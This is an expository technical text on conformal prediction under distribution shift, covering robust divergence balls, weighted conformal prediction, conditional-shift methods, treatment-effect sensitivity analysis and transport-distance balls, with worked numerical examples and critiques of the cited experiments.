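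These conditions hold, for example, when the inputs are normally distributed and the spread of the outcome grows along one direction. They fail if forecasts are poor on very cold and very hot days but good in between. The scores then rise towards both ends of the temperature scale, so a straight line fitted to them can be flat, in which case the regression returns a direction that is mostly noise. Algorithm 1 could still find the hot or the cold days if it sampled a direction close to temperature.

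A 2023 revision of the paper generalises this step by training a flexible model on pairs of cases to predict, from the first case's input, whether that case will have the larger score. The model estimates how hard each input is, measured by the average rank of its score, and can capture difficulty at both ends of a scale. Under the dominance condition, ranking inputs by difficulty leads to the worst direction. Cauchois and colleagues used only linear methods in their experiments with many inputs.

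They describe their method for estimating the shift as "well-motivated, but still heuristic". They concede that the dominance condition is strong and is in tension with the aim of assuming nothing about the distribution, and they list the right level of robustness among their open questions. There is also a gap between the two parts of the theory, because Theorem 1, which gives the coverage over an f-divergence ball, takes ρ as fixed in advance, while here ρ depends on the calibration data. The floor for a single calibration set still applies, because it holds for any threshold.

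### Tests on regression data

Cauchois and colleagues tested the robust sets on nine regression data sets from the public UCI machine learning repository. They randomly divided each data set into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, and repeated this 50 times. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The score was the absolute error, and the target coverage was 95%. They created a covariate shift by weighting each test case in proportion to exp(a vᵀ(x − x̄)), where x is the input, x̄ is the average input, v is the direction in which the inputs vary most, and a ranged from −0.64 to 0.64.

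This experiment used ρ = 0.01 for every data set, rather than an estimated value, because 0.01 was roughly the median chi-squared divergence between the original and the reweighted data. This radius raises the level from 95% to about 97.3%. The experiment therefore shows how the sets perform when the user already knows the approximate size of the shift.

On five of the nine sets, the robust method had average coverage above 95% where the standard method fell short. The shifts in all five were larger than the radius:

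| Data set | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed coverage with ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 | 94% |
| Abalone | 0.03 | 93% |
| Kinematics | 0.04 | 93% |
| Puma | 0.05 | 92% |
| Airfoil | 3.65 | 53% |

The last column follows from the two-cell formula, using the definition of chi-squared that includes the factor ½ and assuming plenty of calibration data. Actual coverage exceeded these lower bounds because a smooth change in the inputs is far from the worst shift of its size.

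Of the other four data sets, ailerons still reached the target, but banking, Boston housing and California housing did not. Cauchois and colleagues attribute the loss to divergences roughly twice as large, but size alone can't explain it, since airfoil had a very large divergence and kept its coverage. The reported numbers also aren't quite consistent. If the median divergence is at least 0.02 in every data set, the median over all of them should also be at least 0.02, not about 0.01.

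### Tests on new image collections

A second group of experiments did estimate ρ, using shifts that nobody had designed. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image classification datasets, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Published models still made 50–100% more errors on the new images. Cauchois and colleagues used 2,000 of the new CIFAR images (CIFAR-10.1), 10,000 new ImageNet images (ImageNetV2), and QMNIST, which adds 50,000 images to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

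They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on 70% of each original collection and calibrated on the other 30%. The score was the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the label. They compared standard sets with robust chi-squared sets over 20 random splits. They estimated ρ in three ways: by sampling directions, by regression, and with a classifier that separates the higher half of the scores from the lower half.

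On CIFAR-10.1, the standard sets covered about 88% of the labels instead of 95%, and on ImageNetV2 about 80% instead of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage throughout, and the three estimates of ρ gave similar results. Cauchois and colleagues show the robust sets' coverage and sizes only in graphs. They judge these sets "not substantially larger" than the standard ones, which they find somewhat surprising for ImageNet because it has many labels.

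The three estimates agree, which is encouraging because they all assume that hard cases lie along some direction in the inputs, and there is no reason to expect a new round of image collection to have shifted the data that way. The agreement may also mean that any moderate increase in the threshold would have helped. Comparing the estimates with a fixed increase, chosen without looking for hard regions, would separate the two explanations.

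The standard sets' loss of coverage also gives a lower bound on the size of the shifts. For coverage to fall from 95% to 88%, the chi-squared divergence of the new scores from the old ones must be at least 0.07²/(2 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 0.052. The same calculation gives 0.056 for ImageNetV2. Careful attempts to reproduce a data set thus caused shifts at least five times as large as the radius in the regression tests. These results come from one older network, and a newer model could lose a different amount of coverage on the same images.

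In a more recent test, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to MNIST and ImageNet images and mislabelled a small fraction of them. Over 30 splits, standard sets lost more coverage as the perturbations grew, while the chi-squared sets and their own robust sets kept valid coverage. But they found no obvious way to choose the chi-squared radius, because it was unclear whether a chi-squared ball contained the perturbed data at all, and they concluded that it has to be tuned empirically. Such tuning requires shifted data, which a hospital that wants protection on its first day with a new scanner does not yet have.

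### When present variation is a poor guide

The procedures fail most clearly when the model is equally accurate for all inputs. Suppose the forecast errors have standard deviation 1 for every input. With plenty of data, every slab then has 90% coverage at the ordinary threshold, and the estimated radius is close to zero. If an ageing sensor later doubles the standard deviation, coverage falls to 59%. The procedures could not have detected this shift from the calibration data, because the calibration cases did not differ in sensor ageing.

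A user whose model is less accurate on hot days would be better protected, because her half-width of 2.47 keeps coverage at 90% or more until all errors have grown by 36%. But this protection against an ageing sensor is accidental. If she improved the model on hot days, the estimated radius would fall, although the sensor would age just as fast. The estimate also does not depend on which changes are likely, so the extra width is unnecessary if hot days become rarer.

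Small samples cause the opposite error. With 1000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, the smallest slabs contain 100 cases, and the observed coverage in each has a standard error of three percentage points. A search through many slabs will find some with coverage well below 90% even if the true coverage is the same everywhere. Noise alone then makes the estimated radius greater than zero.

The argument from present variation is therefore sound for one kind of shift, a change in the mix of known groups. This covers many practical cases, such as moving a model between hospitals that treat the same kinds of patients in different proportions. The argument gives no reason to expect protection against a new disease or instrument.

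### Reporting how large a shift a decision can withstand

Instead of estimating ρ, a user can calculate the largest radius at which her decision would stay the same. Suppose a fruit grower shades his crop whenever the 90% prediction set for tomorrow's maximum includes 24 degrees. The forecast is 21 degrees, and past errors were normal with standard deviation 1. He leaves the crop unshaded as long as the set's half-width is below 3, which is the 99.73% quantile of the old scores. This corresponds to a KL radius of 0.27, so his decision is the same for any smaller radius.

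The grower now knows that his decision holds for every shift with a KL divergence below 0.27. If the errors stay normal around zero, this includes any increase in their standard deviation up to about 1.55. He still has to judge whether a larger shift is plausible, but that judgement is separate from the calculation, and someone who disagrees with him can see where. Sometimes the answer will be obvious, because the decision changes at a tiny radius or holds for every shift anyone has seen.

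The size of the calibration set limits the radius an analyst can report. With 1000 examples and 90% coverage, any KL radius above 0.37 gives an infinite threshold, so the data can't support a claim about larger shifts without further assumptions.

The 2023 revision by Cauchois and colleagues includes a related analysis that estimates how sensitive a predictive method is to shifts of size ρ in a chosen input, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These estimates can help a user choose which inputs to monitor, though they don't predict how much an input will shift.

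### Estimating the shift from new inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the new population often arrive well before the outcomes. By comparing them with the calibration inputs, a user can estimate how far the distribution of inputs has moved. For the KL divergence, the total shift is the sum of two parts:

D(new cases‖old cases) = D(new inputs‖old inputs) + average D(new outcomes given x‖old outcomes given x),

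where the average is over the new inputs. Unlabelled data provide an estimate of the first term only. When the standard deviation of the forecast errors doubles and the inputs stay the same, this term is 0, although the total is 0.81. A user who sets ρ to the divergence of the inputs is therefore assuming that there is no conditional shift. If she is willing to assume that, reweighting the calibration scores by the density ratio of the inputs is usually less wasteful than guarding against a whole ball, provided she can estimate the ratio.

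*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses distances between score distributions to bound the total coverage gap that a shift causes. It extends the bounds to unlabelled test data by using the structure of their scores. In its experiments, this approach considerably reduced the gap for a range of shifts. In classification, unlabelled inputs carry some information about the true scores, because the model assigns each input one score per possible label, and the true score must be one of them. If an image can only be a cat, with score 0.1, or a dog, with score 3, then its true score is either 0.1 or 3. A narrower range of possible scores leaves less room for an unseen conditional shift.

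### Learning from past shifts

An organisation that has been through several shifts can use them to choose ρ for the next one. Suppose a company has introduced the same diagnostic model in several hospitals and later collected the outcomes. For each hospital, it finds the quantile level of the original calibration scores that would have given 90% coverage there. It converts this level into a radius as in Algorithm 1, setting the radius to zero if the ordinary level was already sufficient. It does not need to estimate density ratios.

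The company can treat these radii as scores and apply conformal prediction to them. With nine past hospitals, it takes the largest of the nine radii. If the tenth hospital is exchangeable with the others, this radius is large enough with probability at least 90%. When it is large enough and there is plenty of calibration data, coverage is 90%, so overall coverage is guaranteed to be at least 81%. To guarantee 90% overall, the company could aim for 95% in both steps, but would then need at least 19 past hospitals.

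*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers balls defined by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. It cautions that a radius derived from a conformal threshold controls the quantile the user wanted but doesn't certify that the ball contains the true distribution. The same caution applies here, so a radius that would have given 90% coverage at nine hospitals may be too small for 99% coverage at the same hospitals. The paper also allows choosing the radius by validation or treating it as a design parameter that trades robustness against caution.

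*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) trains a model to predict the required radius for each new problem, then adds a margin based on the model's errors on separate calibration problems. The guarantee requires the calibration problems and the new one to be exchangeable, as when a simulator generates them independently. The paper excludes successive periods of a single time series, since assigning them to different folds doesn't make them exchangeable. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a KL ball. A world model is a learned simulator that an agent uses for planning, and the ball is meant to contain the distribution of the simulator's internal state implied by later observations. The radius is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, and the guarantee again assumes that calibration and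 test samples are exchangeable.

All these methods assume that new shifts resemble past shifts, instead of assuming that new cases resemble past cases. This can be an improvement, because hospitals may differ greatly from one another while the tenth differs about as much as the first nine did. But past shifts are few and often related. If the same software update affected six of the nine hospitals, the company has seen fewer than nine independent shifts. And if the tenth hospital opens during a pandemic, the largest radius measured at the first nine in ordinary times may be far too small.

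## Separating a shift in the inputs from a shift in the outcome given the inputs

A ball around the joint distribution must be large enough to cover both the shift in the inputs and any conditional shift. With many inputs, the input shift alone can require a very large radius.

Suppose a model uses 20 independent, normally distributed inputs, and the mean of each shifts by 0.3 standard deviations. Each input adds 0.3²/2, or 0.045, to the KL divergence, for a total of 0.9. At a 90% target, a radius of 0.9 requires a threshold that only one calibration score in 209,000 exceeds, so a finite threshold requires about that many calibration examples. If forecast errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the interval's half-width increases from 1.645 to 4.57. But if outcomes depend on the inputs just as before and the errors have the same spread everywhere, the score distribution doesn't change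 and the ordinary interval is still valid.

If the size of the errors depends on only one of the 20 inputs, the scores can diverge by at most 0.045, and a level of 0.966 is enough. Computing the radius from the raw inputs therefore makes the level higher than necessary. A user could avoid this by working out which inputs affect the errors, but doesn't need to if they reweight the calibration data.

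### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration score a weight that reflects how much more common its input has become. Let w(x) be the density of the input x after the shift divided by its density before. For a new input x, the i-th calibration score gets the weight

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

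The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score that stands in for the unknown test score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary split conformal rule.

As an example, take nine calibration days, six mild and three hot, and a coverage target of 80%. Next season, the share of hot days rises from a third to two thirds. The density ratio is 2 for hot days and ½ for mild ones. Only relative weights matter, so we can use 4 and 1. If tomorrow is hot, the calculation is:

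| Score | Day | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | mild | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | mild | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | mild | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | mild | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | hot | 4 | 8 |
| 1.0 | mild | 1 | 9 |
| 1.3 | mild | 1 | 10 |
| 1.6 | hot | 4 | 14 |
| 2.1 | hot | 4 | 18 |
| ∞ | tomorrow | 4 | 22 |

The running total must reach 80% of 22, which is 17.6, so the threshold is 2.1. The ordinary rule would take the eighth smallest score, 1.6.

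To see why this works, suppose someone reveals all ten days with their scores but not which is the test day. Without a shift, each day is equally likely to be the test day. With the shift, the probability is proportional to the density ratio, so it is 4/22 for each hot day and 1/22 for each mild one. Tibshirani and colleagues call data with this property weighted exchangeable. The true test score is therefore at or below the weighted 80% quantile of the ten scores with probability at least 80%. As in the ordinary rank argument, replacing the unknown test score with infinity doesn't change whether the true score falls within the threshold. Coverage is at least 1 − α for any score function if the ratio is correct, the distribution of the outcome given the input is unchanged, and every new input was possible before the shift.

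They tested the method on NASA measurements of airfoil noise, one of the data sets Cauchois and colleagues used. In each of 5000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the 1503 observations, calibrated on another quarter and resampled test cases to shift the distribution of two of the five inputs. The ordinary sets had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Simulations in *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) gave a similar result when the spread of the test inputs was 20% larger or smaller than that of the calibration inputs.

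### Extreme or badly estimated weights

If nine tenths of next season's days are hot, a hot day needs 18 times the weight of a mild one. For a hot test day, the total weight is 78, but the nine calibration scores hold only 60 of it, less than the required 62.4, so the threshold is infinite. This happens whenever the test case's own weight is more than a fraction α of the total. For a mild test day the threshold is still 2.1, so whether the same calibration data give a useful interval can depend on the input.

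Large weights also make coverage vary more from one calibration set to the next, because a few cases determine the threshold. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is a common measure of this. On the airfoil data, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted test cases with a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size. Its coverage varied about as much as that of the weighted method with the full calibration set.

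When the 20 inputs each move by 0.3 standard deviations, the effective sample size is about a sixth of n, so 1000 calibration examples are equivalent to about 165. If the errors don't depend on the inputs, the standard deviation of coverage rises from just under one percentage point to about 2.3. This is still far better than needing 209,000 examples. But the effective sample size shrinks exponentially with the squared size of the shift, so if each input moves by 0.5 standard deviations instead, it falls to 1/148 of n.

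The density ratio in this example has no upper limit, so a bound based on the largest weight would be useless. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that coverage given the calibration data depends instead on a quantity that combines the chi-squared divergence of the shift with the average weight in the most heavily weighted share α of the new population. Raising the level by an explicit amount then gives the target coverage for most calibration sets.

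The user must usually estimate the ratio. She labels the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns an input probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. On the airfoil data, weights from logistic regression and from random forests both gave 91.0% average coverage. Logistic regression had an advantage because the artificial shift had exactly the form it assumes.

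The random forests produced more variable intervals, some of them much longer. In about 2% of cases they estimated p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore kept p between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) studies this kind of cap as a general remedy. A cap makes the threshold more stable, but the capped weights correspond to a somewhat different population from the real one.

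*KMM-CP* (2026) warns that classifiers can give highly variable weights when old and new inputs overlap little, and that estimating the two densities separately works poorly with many inputs. It instead chooses weights that make the averages of many functions of the inputs agree between the two samples. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) adds a check on whether proposed weights are credible for the incoming inputs before they are used for calibration. Even weights that pass this check don't protect against a conditional shift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), which allows weights chosen in advance, for example by recency, also points out this limit.

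### A ball around the outcome given the input

Ai and Ren drop the assumption of a pure covariate shift. They reweight for the change in the inputs and use an f-divergence ball only for what unlabelled data can't show. With P₀ and P again standing for the distributions before and after the shift, they assume that, for almost every input x,

D(P(Y | X = x) ‖ P₀(Y | X = x)) ≤ ρ.

The inputs may shift by any amount, as long as no new input was impossible before. The method, weighted robust conformal prediction, has these steps:

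1. Fit the model on half of the labelled data and compute the calibration scores on the other half.
2. Split the unlabelled test inputs in half. For each half, train a classifier to separate the model-fitting inputs from the test inputs in the other half, and convert its probabilities into weights.
3. Compute the adjusted level β for α, f and ρ, as for a joint ball.
4. For each test input, take the weighted quantile of the calibration scores at level β instead of 1 − α, and return every outcome whose score is at most this threshold.

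With ρ = 0, this is weighted conformal prediction. With equal weights, it is essentially the joint-ball method of Cauchois and colleagues.

The proof uses an intermediate population that has the new inputs but the old relationship between inputs and outcomes. Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least β on this population, which differs from the real one only by the conditional shift. At each input, the two-cell argument limits how much that shift can reduce coverage, and Jensen's inequality extends the limit to the average over inputs. If the user knows the weights, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for the KL and chi-squared divergences at any radius.

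The assumption is stricter than this result requires. The divergence of the real population from the intermediate one equals the conditional divergence averaged over the new inputs, so only that average has to be at most ρ. A conditional divergence of 0.1 that affects a tenth of patients adds only 0.01 to the average.

Suppose the 20 inputs shift as before and the outcomes given the inputs also shift by a KL divergence of 0.01. A joint ball needs a radius of 0.91 and about 231,000 calibration examples. The method of Ai and Ren uses the level 0.937, which gives a half-width of about 1.86 for normal errors. With 1000 examples, fewer than 1% of new inputs have a weight large enough to make the threshold infinite.

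### The guarantee with estimated weights

When the weights come from a classifier, the guarantee loses a term for the estimation error. Write ŵ for the estimated weight function, scaled to average 1 over the old inputs, and g for the function that gives the lowest coverage in the ball. For divergences and radii that allow full protection, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ g′(β) · E₀|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

Half the average error in the estimated weights is the total variation distance between the input population they describe and the real one. The guarantee falls by this distance times the slope g′(β). With the KL divergence and a 90% target, the slope is about 1.25 for ρ = 0.01 and 1.84 for ρ = 0.05, so a distance of 0.04 lowers the guarantee by 5 percentage points at the smaller radius and by 7.3 at the larger. The same error in the weights therefore lowers the guarantee more when the user allows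 for more conditional shift.

For problems with many inputs, where the weights are hardest to estimate, Ai and Ren offer a second version. It also trains a model m̂(x; t) for the probability that the score at input x is at most t. It then estimates coverage at threshold t, in the intermediate population, as the sum of two averages:

- the average of m̂(x; t) over the new inputs
- the weighted average, over the calibration data, of the difference between what happened (1 if the score was at most t, otherwise 0) and m̂(Xᵢ; t)

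If the model m̂ is correct, the differences average out to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, the second average cancels the model's error. The threshold is the smallest t for which the estimate is at least β at t and at all larger values.

The shortfall in coverage now depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so one good estimate can make up for a mediocre one. But the bound also contains the term √(16w²ₘₐₓ/n + 2/m), where wₘₐₓ is the largest scaled weight, n is the number of calibration examples and m is the number of test inputs used. With n = m = 1000 and no weight above 3, this term is 0.38. At a 90% target and a KL radius of 0.01, the theorem then guarantees only about 42% coverage, even if both estimates are perfect. The theorem is useful for understanding how the errors combine, but users can't rely on it for a coverage figure at ordinary sample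 sizes.

The 2025 revision also covers an estimated radius. If the estimate is independent of the data used to build the sets and at least as large as the true conditional shift, the same guarantee holds. Ai and Ren suggest estimating the radius from a small labelled sample of the new population, or computing the sets for several radii when no such sample exists.

### Experiments against the joint ball

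Ai and Ren first simulated 50 normally distributed inputs and an outcome that depends linearly on ten of them, with errors of standard deviation 1. They shifted the means of two inputs by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8. They also made errors above 1.86 in absolute value 1.59 times as common and smaller errors 4% less common. For a linear model that fits perfectly, this change in the errors is the worst possible conditional shift with a KL divergence of 0.01. They used half of the 2000 labelled cases for calibration, aimed for 90% coverage, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

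For the joint ball, they set the radius to the conditional radius plus the estimated KL divergence of the inputs.

| Method | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | below 90% | short |
| Weighted conformal | below 90% | short |
| Joint ball | well above 90% | often infinite |
| Ai and Ren, both versions, at ρ = 0.01 | close to 90% | finite and informative |

The intervals are infinite because the radius is too large. When the input means shift by 0.8, the KL divergence of the inputs alone is 0.64, but 1000 calibration examples give finite intervals only for a radius of at most 0.37. When the means shift by 0.5, the total divergence is 0.26, and even a perfect estimate of it gives a half-width of about 3 instead of 1.86.

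The comparison puts the joint ball at a disadvantage, however. The errors don't depend on the inputs in this simulation, so the input shift hardly changes the scores of a well-fitted model. Someone who knew this could have set the joint ball's radius to about 0.01 and obtained almost the same intervals without any weights. The experiment shows how much wider the intervals become when the radius is computed from the inputs, which may be the only radius available to someone who knows little about the errors.

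Three further tests, all with an 80% target and 100 random splits, involved shifts that were less tidy:

- **Student mindsets.** The task was to predict how students would do after an intervention that they had not received, using 3,384 students who had. Ai and Ren generated the outcomes themselves, partly from real data, and hid two relevant variables.
- **Income.** They trained on census records from New York and predicted whether people in South Dakota earned at least 50,000 dollars. They drew 2000 people from each state in every split.
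- **Sharing COVID headlines.** They used 811 participants in one study to predict how willing 1,583 participants in a replication would be to share headlines.

In every experiment, coverage was below the 80% target for ordinary and weighted conformal prediction, although weighting helped somewhat on the income and headline data. The joint ball's coverage was always above the target. Both versions of the new method came close to the target over a wide range of radii, with smaller sets than the joint ball. Ai and Ren report coverage and set size only in graphs.

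In the income and headline tests, the radii ran from 0.005 to 0.04. With the KL divergence, this means aiming for between 84% and 90% coverage to reach 80%. The conditional shifts therefore had a mild effect on coverage. The tests don't show how someone without labels from South Dakota would have known this range was right.

### Hidden confounding in treatment effects

The same two kinds of shift arise when a doctor wants to know what a drug would do for a particular patient. The individual treatment effect is the difference between the patient's outcome with the drug, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), and nobody observes both. To predict Y(1) for the whole population, an analyst has to learn from the patients who took the drug, and they may differ from those who did not.

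Part of the difference is visible in the patients' records. Let e(x), the propensity score, be the probability that a patient with record x receives the drug. Weighting each treated patient by 1/e(x) corrects for this part of the difference. A treated patient who had a 20% chance of treatment gets four times the weight of one who had an 80% chance. If the records contain everything that affects both treatment and outcome, no conditional shift remains, and weighted conformal prediction is enough.

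But doctors may have given the drug only to patients in critical condition, without recording the condition. The treated patients would then do worse than others with the same record. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, limit such hidden confounding by assuming that learning the hidden factor would change a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. For patients with the same record, the density ratio of Y(1) between the untreated and the treated then lies between 1/Γ and Γ. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) independently developed an equivalent algorithm.

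Ai and Ren instead apply the penalty f to the factor by which the hidden variable changes each record's odds of treatment, and require only the average penalty to be at most ρ, in both the treated and untreated groups. The data processing inequality then implies that the conditional shift in Y(1) from treated to untreated patients lies in an f-divergence ball of radius ρ, so their method applies directly. The shift from treated patients to the whole population has a smaller bound, (1 − e(x))ρ, because the whole population includes the treated patients.

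An interval for the effect requires prediction sets for both Y(1) and Y(0). The analyst can build each set at 95% coverage and subtract every value in the Y(0) set from every value in the Y(1) set, which gives at least 90% coverage for the effect.

### A bound on every ratio or on the average

Neither of the two assumptions always gives smaller sets. Suppose we want to predict Y(1) for untreated patients with 90% coverage, and the confounding bound is the same for every record. Under the density-ratio bound, the worst shift makes scores above the threshold Γ times as common, so the required level is 1 − 0.1/Γ, or 0.95 for Γ = 2. A KL ball that includes every shift with ratios between ½ and 2 must have a radius of 0.231, which requires a level of 0.996. The ball also includes shifts with ratios above 2, so if the analyst knows that no ratio exceeds 2, using the ball makes the sets larger than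 necessary.

The average bound is better when strong confounding is rare. Suppose one in a thousand treated patients carries an unrecorded risk factor, and it is five times as common among untreated patients with the same record. The density-ratio bound then requires Γ = 5 and a level of 0.98. The KL divergence is only 0.004, so a level of 0.925 is enough under the average bound. If the factor could change the odds without limit in a few patients, no finite Γ would be valid, but the average might still be small.

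Jin and colleagues also compare their bound with the joint ball. Their lower and upper limits on the density ratio depend on the input, so a large but known shift in the inputs does not by itself enlarge the set of possible distributions. With no hidden confounding, the two limits are equal and only one distribution is possible, however different the treated and untreated patients are. If the two groups differ greatly, a joint ball would need a large radius to include that distribution.

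Jin and colleagues report each person's result as a Γ-value, the smallest Γ at which the prediction interval for the effect includes zero. It resembles the largest radius at which the fruit grower's decision stays the same. On a data set about the mindset intervention, with 90% intervals, 7.2% of students had Γ-values above 2, and some reached 5. For a single student, if the true confounding is at most 2, the probability of wrongly declaring a positive effect at this threshold is at most 10%. That guarantee doesn't extend to the selected students as a group. Only 7.2% of students passed the threshold, so a 10% error rate among all students doesn't by itself rule out that every one of those selected is an error. They leave inference about such groups to separate work.

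Observational data can't determine the true value of Γ or ρ. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) describes how data from a randomised trial, when one exists, can be used to estimate the density ratio between the population under intervention and the observed one. This ratio accounts for hidden confounding, so weighted conformal prediction can use it without assuming a bound.

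## Other ways to measure the distance between distributions

Suppose a weather service issues forecasts and records temperatures in tenths of a degree, and a fault then makes the sensor add 0.05 degrees to every reading. Every new reading, such as 21.35, was impossible before the fault, so the KL and chi-squared divergences of the new data from the old are infinite, and the total variation is 1, its maximum. Yet if the recorded errors were roughly normal with standard deviation 1, the 90% threshold is 1.6, and the fault lowers coverage only from 90.1% to 89.0%. Adding 0.05 to the threshold is enough to restore it. Without the rounding, the KL divergence would be only 0.00125.

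An f-divergence also ignores how far probability moves. Suppose a hospital's patients are all either 30 or 70 years old, and the share of the older group rises from 10% to 11%. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, even though one patient in a hundred has been replaced by someone 40 years older.

Transport distances measure this movement by pairing each old case with a new one and computing the distance between them. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is the smallest ε for which some pairing puts every old case within ε of its new one. It is 0.05 for the faulty sensor and 40 years for the hospital. A ball with a small W∞ radius therefore contains the fault but not the change in patients, and the reverse is true of a small KL ball.

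W∞ also has a weakness, because it depends only on the longest move. Suppose the forecast errors are exactly normal and their standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1. An error of size z then becomes 1.1z, so it moves by 0.1z. This distance has no upper limit, so W∞ is infinite, even though the KL divergence of the same shift is only 0.0097.

### Small moves everywhere and large moves for a few cases

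Aolaritei and colleagues combine the two kinds of change in a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which has a local parameter ε and a global parameter ρ. A distribution is in the ball if some pairing with the calibration distribution leaves at most a share ρ of the pairs more than ε apart. Equivalently, we can get it from the calibration distribution by moving every case by up to ε, then moving up to a share ρ of them anywhere. The ball is a total variation ball when ε = 0 and a W∞ ball when ρ = 0.

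The effect on coverage depends on how far the scores can move. Suppose moving a case by some distance changes its score by at most k times that distance. If the cases shift within a ball with parameters ε and ρ, the scores then shift within a ball with parameters kε and ρ. If the score is the absolute error and only the outcome changes, k is 1. If the input changes, k depends on how steeply the model's forecast varies with the input. From here on, ε refers to the movement of the scores.

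Let F(s) be the share of calibration scores up to s, and let t be the threshold. A score that was at most t − ε is still at most t after a local move, so if all moves were local, coverage would be at least F(t − ε). The global moves can remove at most another share ρ. Coverage is therefore at least

F(t − ε) − ρ.

Some distributions in the ball come arbitrarily close to this floor. To construct one, raise every score by ε and then lift a share ρ of the scores from just below t to just above it. The threshold is thus high enough if F(t − ε) is at least 1 − α + ρ, which makes the worst-case quantile

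(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε.

The global part raises the level, exactly as total variation does, and the local part adds a fixed amount to the threshold. Rahaman and colleagues use the same formula to plan a robot's route. As with a total variation ball, no finite threshold is enough if ρ exceeds α. For this case, Aolaritei and colleagues give the upper end of the calibration distribution as the worst-case quantile, but their own example moves the scores towards infinity.

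With n independent calibration examples, the plain quantile at level 1 − α + ρ guarantees coverage of at least ⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉/(n + 1) − ρ. For n = 100, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, this bound is 89.1%. Their correction takes the 94th smallest score before adding ε, although the 93rd is enough to guarantee 90% coverage by the same proof. A finite threshold requires at least 12 calibration examples for ρ = 0.02 and 99 for ρ = 0.09, whatever the value of ε.

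### Choosing the two parameters

When the standard deviation of the forecast errors rises to 1.1, many different Lévy–Prokhorov balls contain the shift. A larger ε leaves fewer cases for the global part to account for. Measured on the absolute errors, with plenty of calibration data and a 90% target, some of the possible choices are:

| Local part ε | Smallest ρ that contains the shift | Half-width |
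|---|---|---|
| 0 (total variation) | 0.046 | 1.93 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 1.85 |

The best choice in the table gives almost exactly the half-width that someone who knew the shift would use, while the KL ball gives 1.86. The advantage is greater when the standard deviation doubles. With ε = 1.3 and ρ = 0.054, the half-width is 3.29, which is again the width needed, compared with 4.4 for the KL ball. But the user has to know more about the shift. With ε = 0.9, ρ must be at least 0.105 for the ball to contain the distribution with the doubled standard deviation, and the prediction set then includes every outcome.

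The calibration data don't determine ε or ρ, but the application sometimes does. ε has the same units as the score, and a manufacturer may state a sensor's tolerance in those units. A natural value for ρ is the share of cases with recording errors, which an audit can estimate. KL and chi-squared radii have no such direct interpretation.

A transport ball can also allow for the randomness of the calibration sample. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* centres a W∞ ball on the observed scores and adds its radius to their 1 − α quantile. If the scores lie in a bounded interval and their density never falls below m there, a radius of

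(1/m)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, this adds 0.043. A further W∞ shift of size ε adds ε on top. Users rarely know m, however, and for normal or exponential scores no positive m exists.

The paper therefore also tries radii chosen by hand. With 1000 exponential scores and a 90% target, the threshold averages 2.48, while the true quantile is 2.30. Raising the quantile level by the cruder of Vovk's bounds gives 2.80, but the exact binomial version of that correction gives a little under 2.5 and needs no assumption about the density. So for sampling error alone, there is little reason to prefer an added margin unless there are too few scores for a finite conformal threshold.

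### Tests with noisy images and moved cameras

Aolaritei and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage in the tests on noisy MNIST and ImageNet images described earlier, and used the negative logarithm of the label's estimated probability as the score. The noise was uniform between −u and u, and a share p of the labels was wrong. They tested three combinations of u and p, from u = 0.25 and p = 0.01 to u = 1 and p = 0.05.

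They set ρ equal to p. For ε, the theory requires the noise level times the constant k, but their estimates of k were so large that the bound was loose. They used k = 2 because it gave valid coverage in their experiments. At the highest noise level, they therefore took the 95% quantile and added 2. Since the score is a logarithm, adding 2 lowers the probability a label needs for inclusion to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be.

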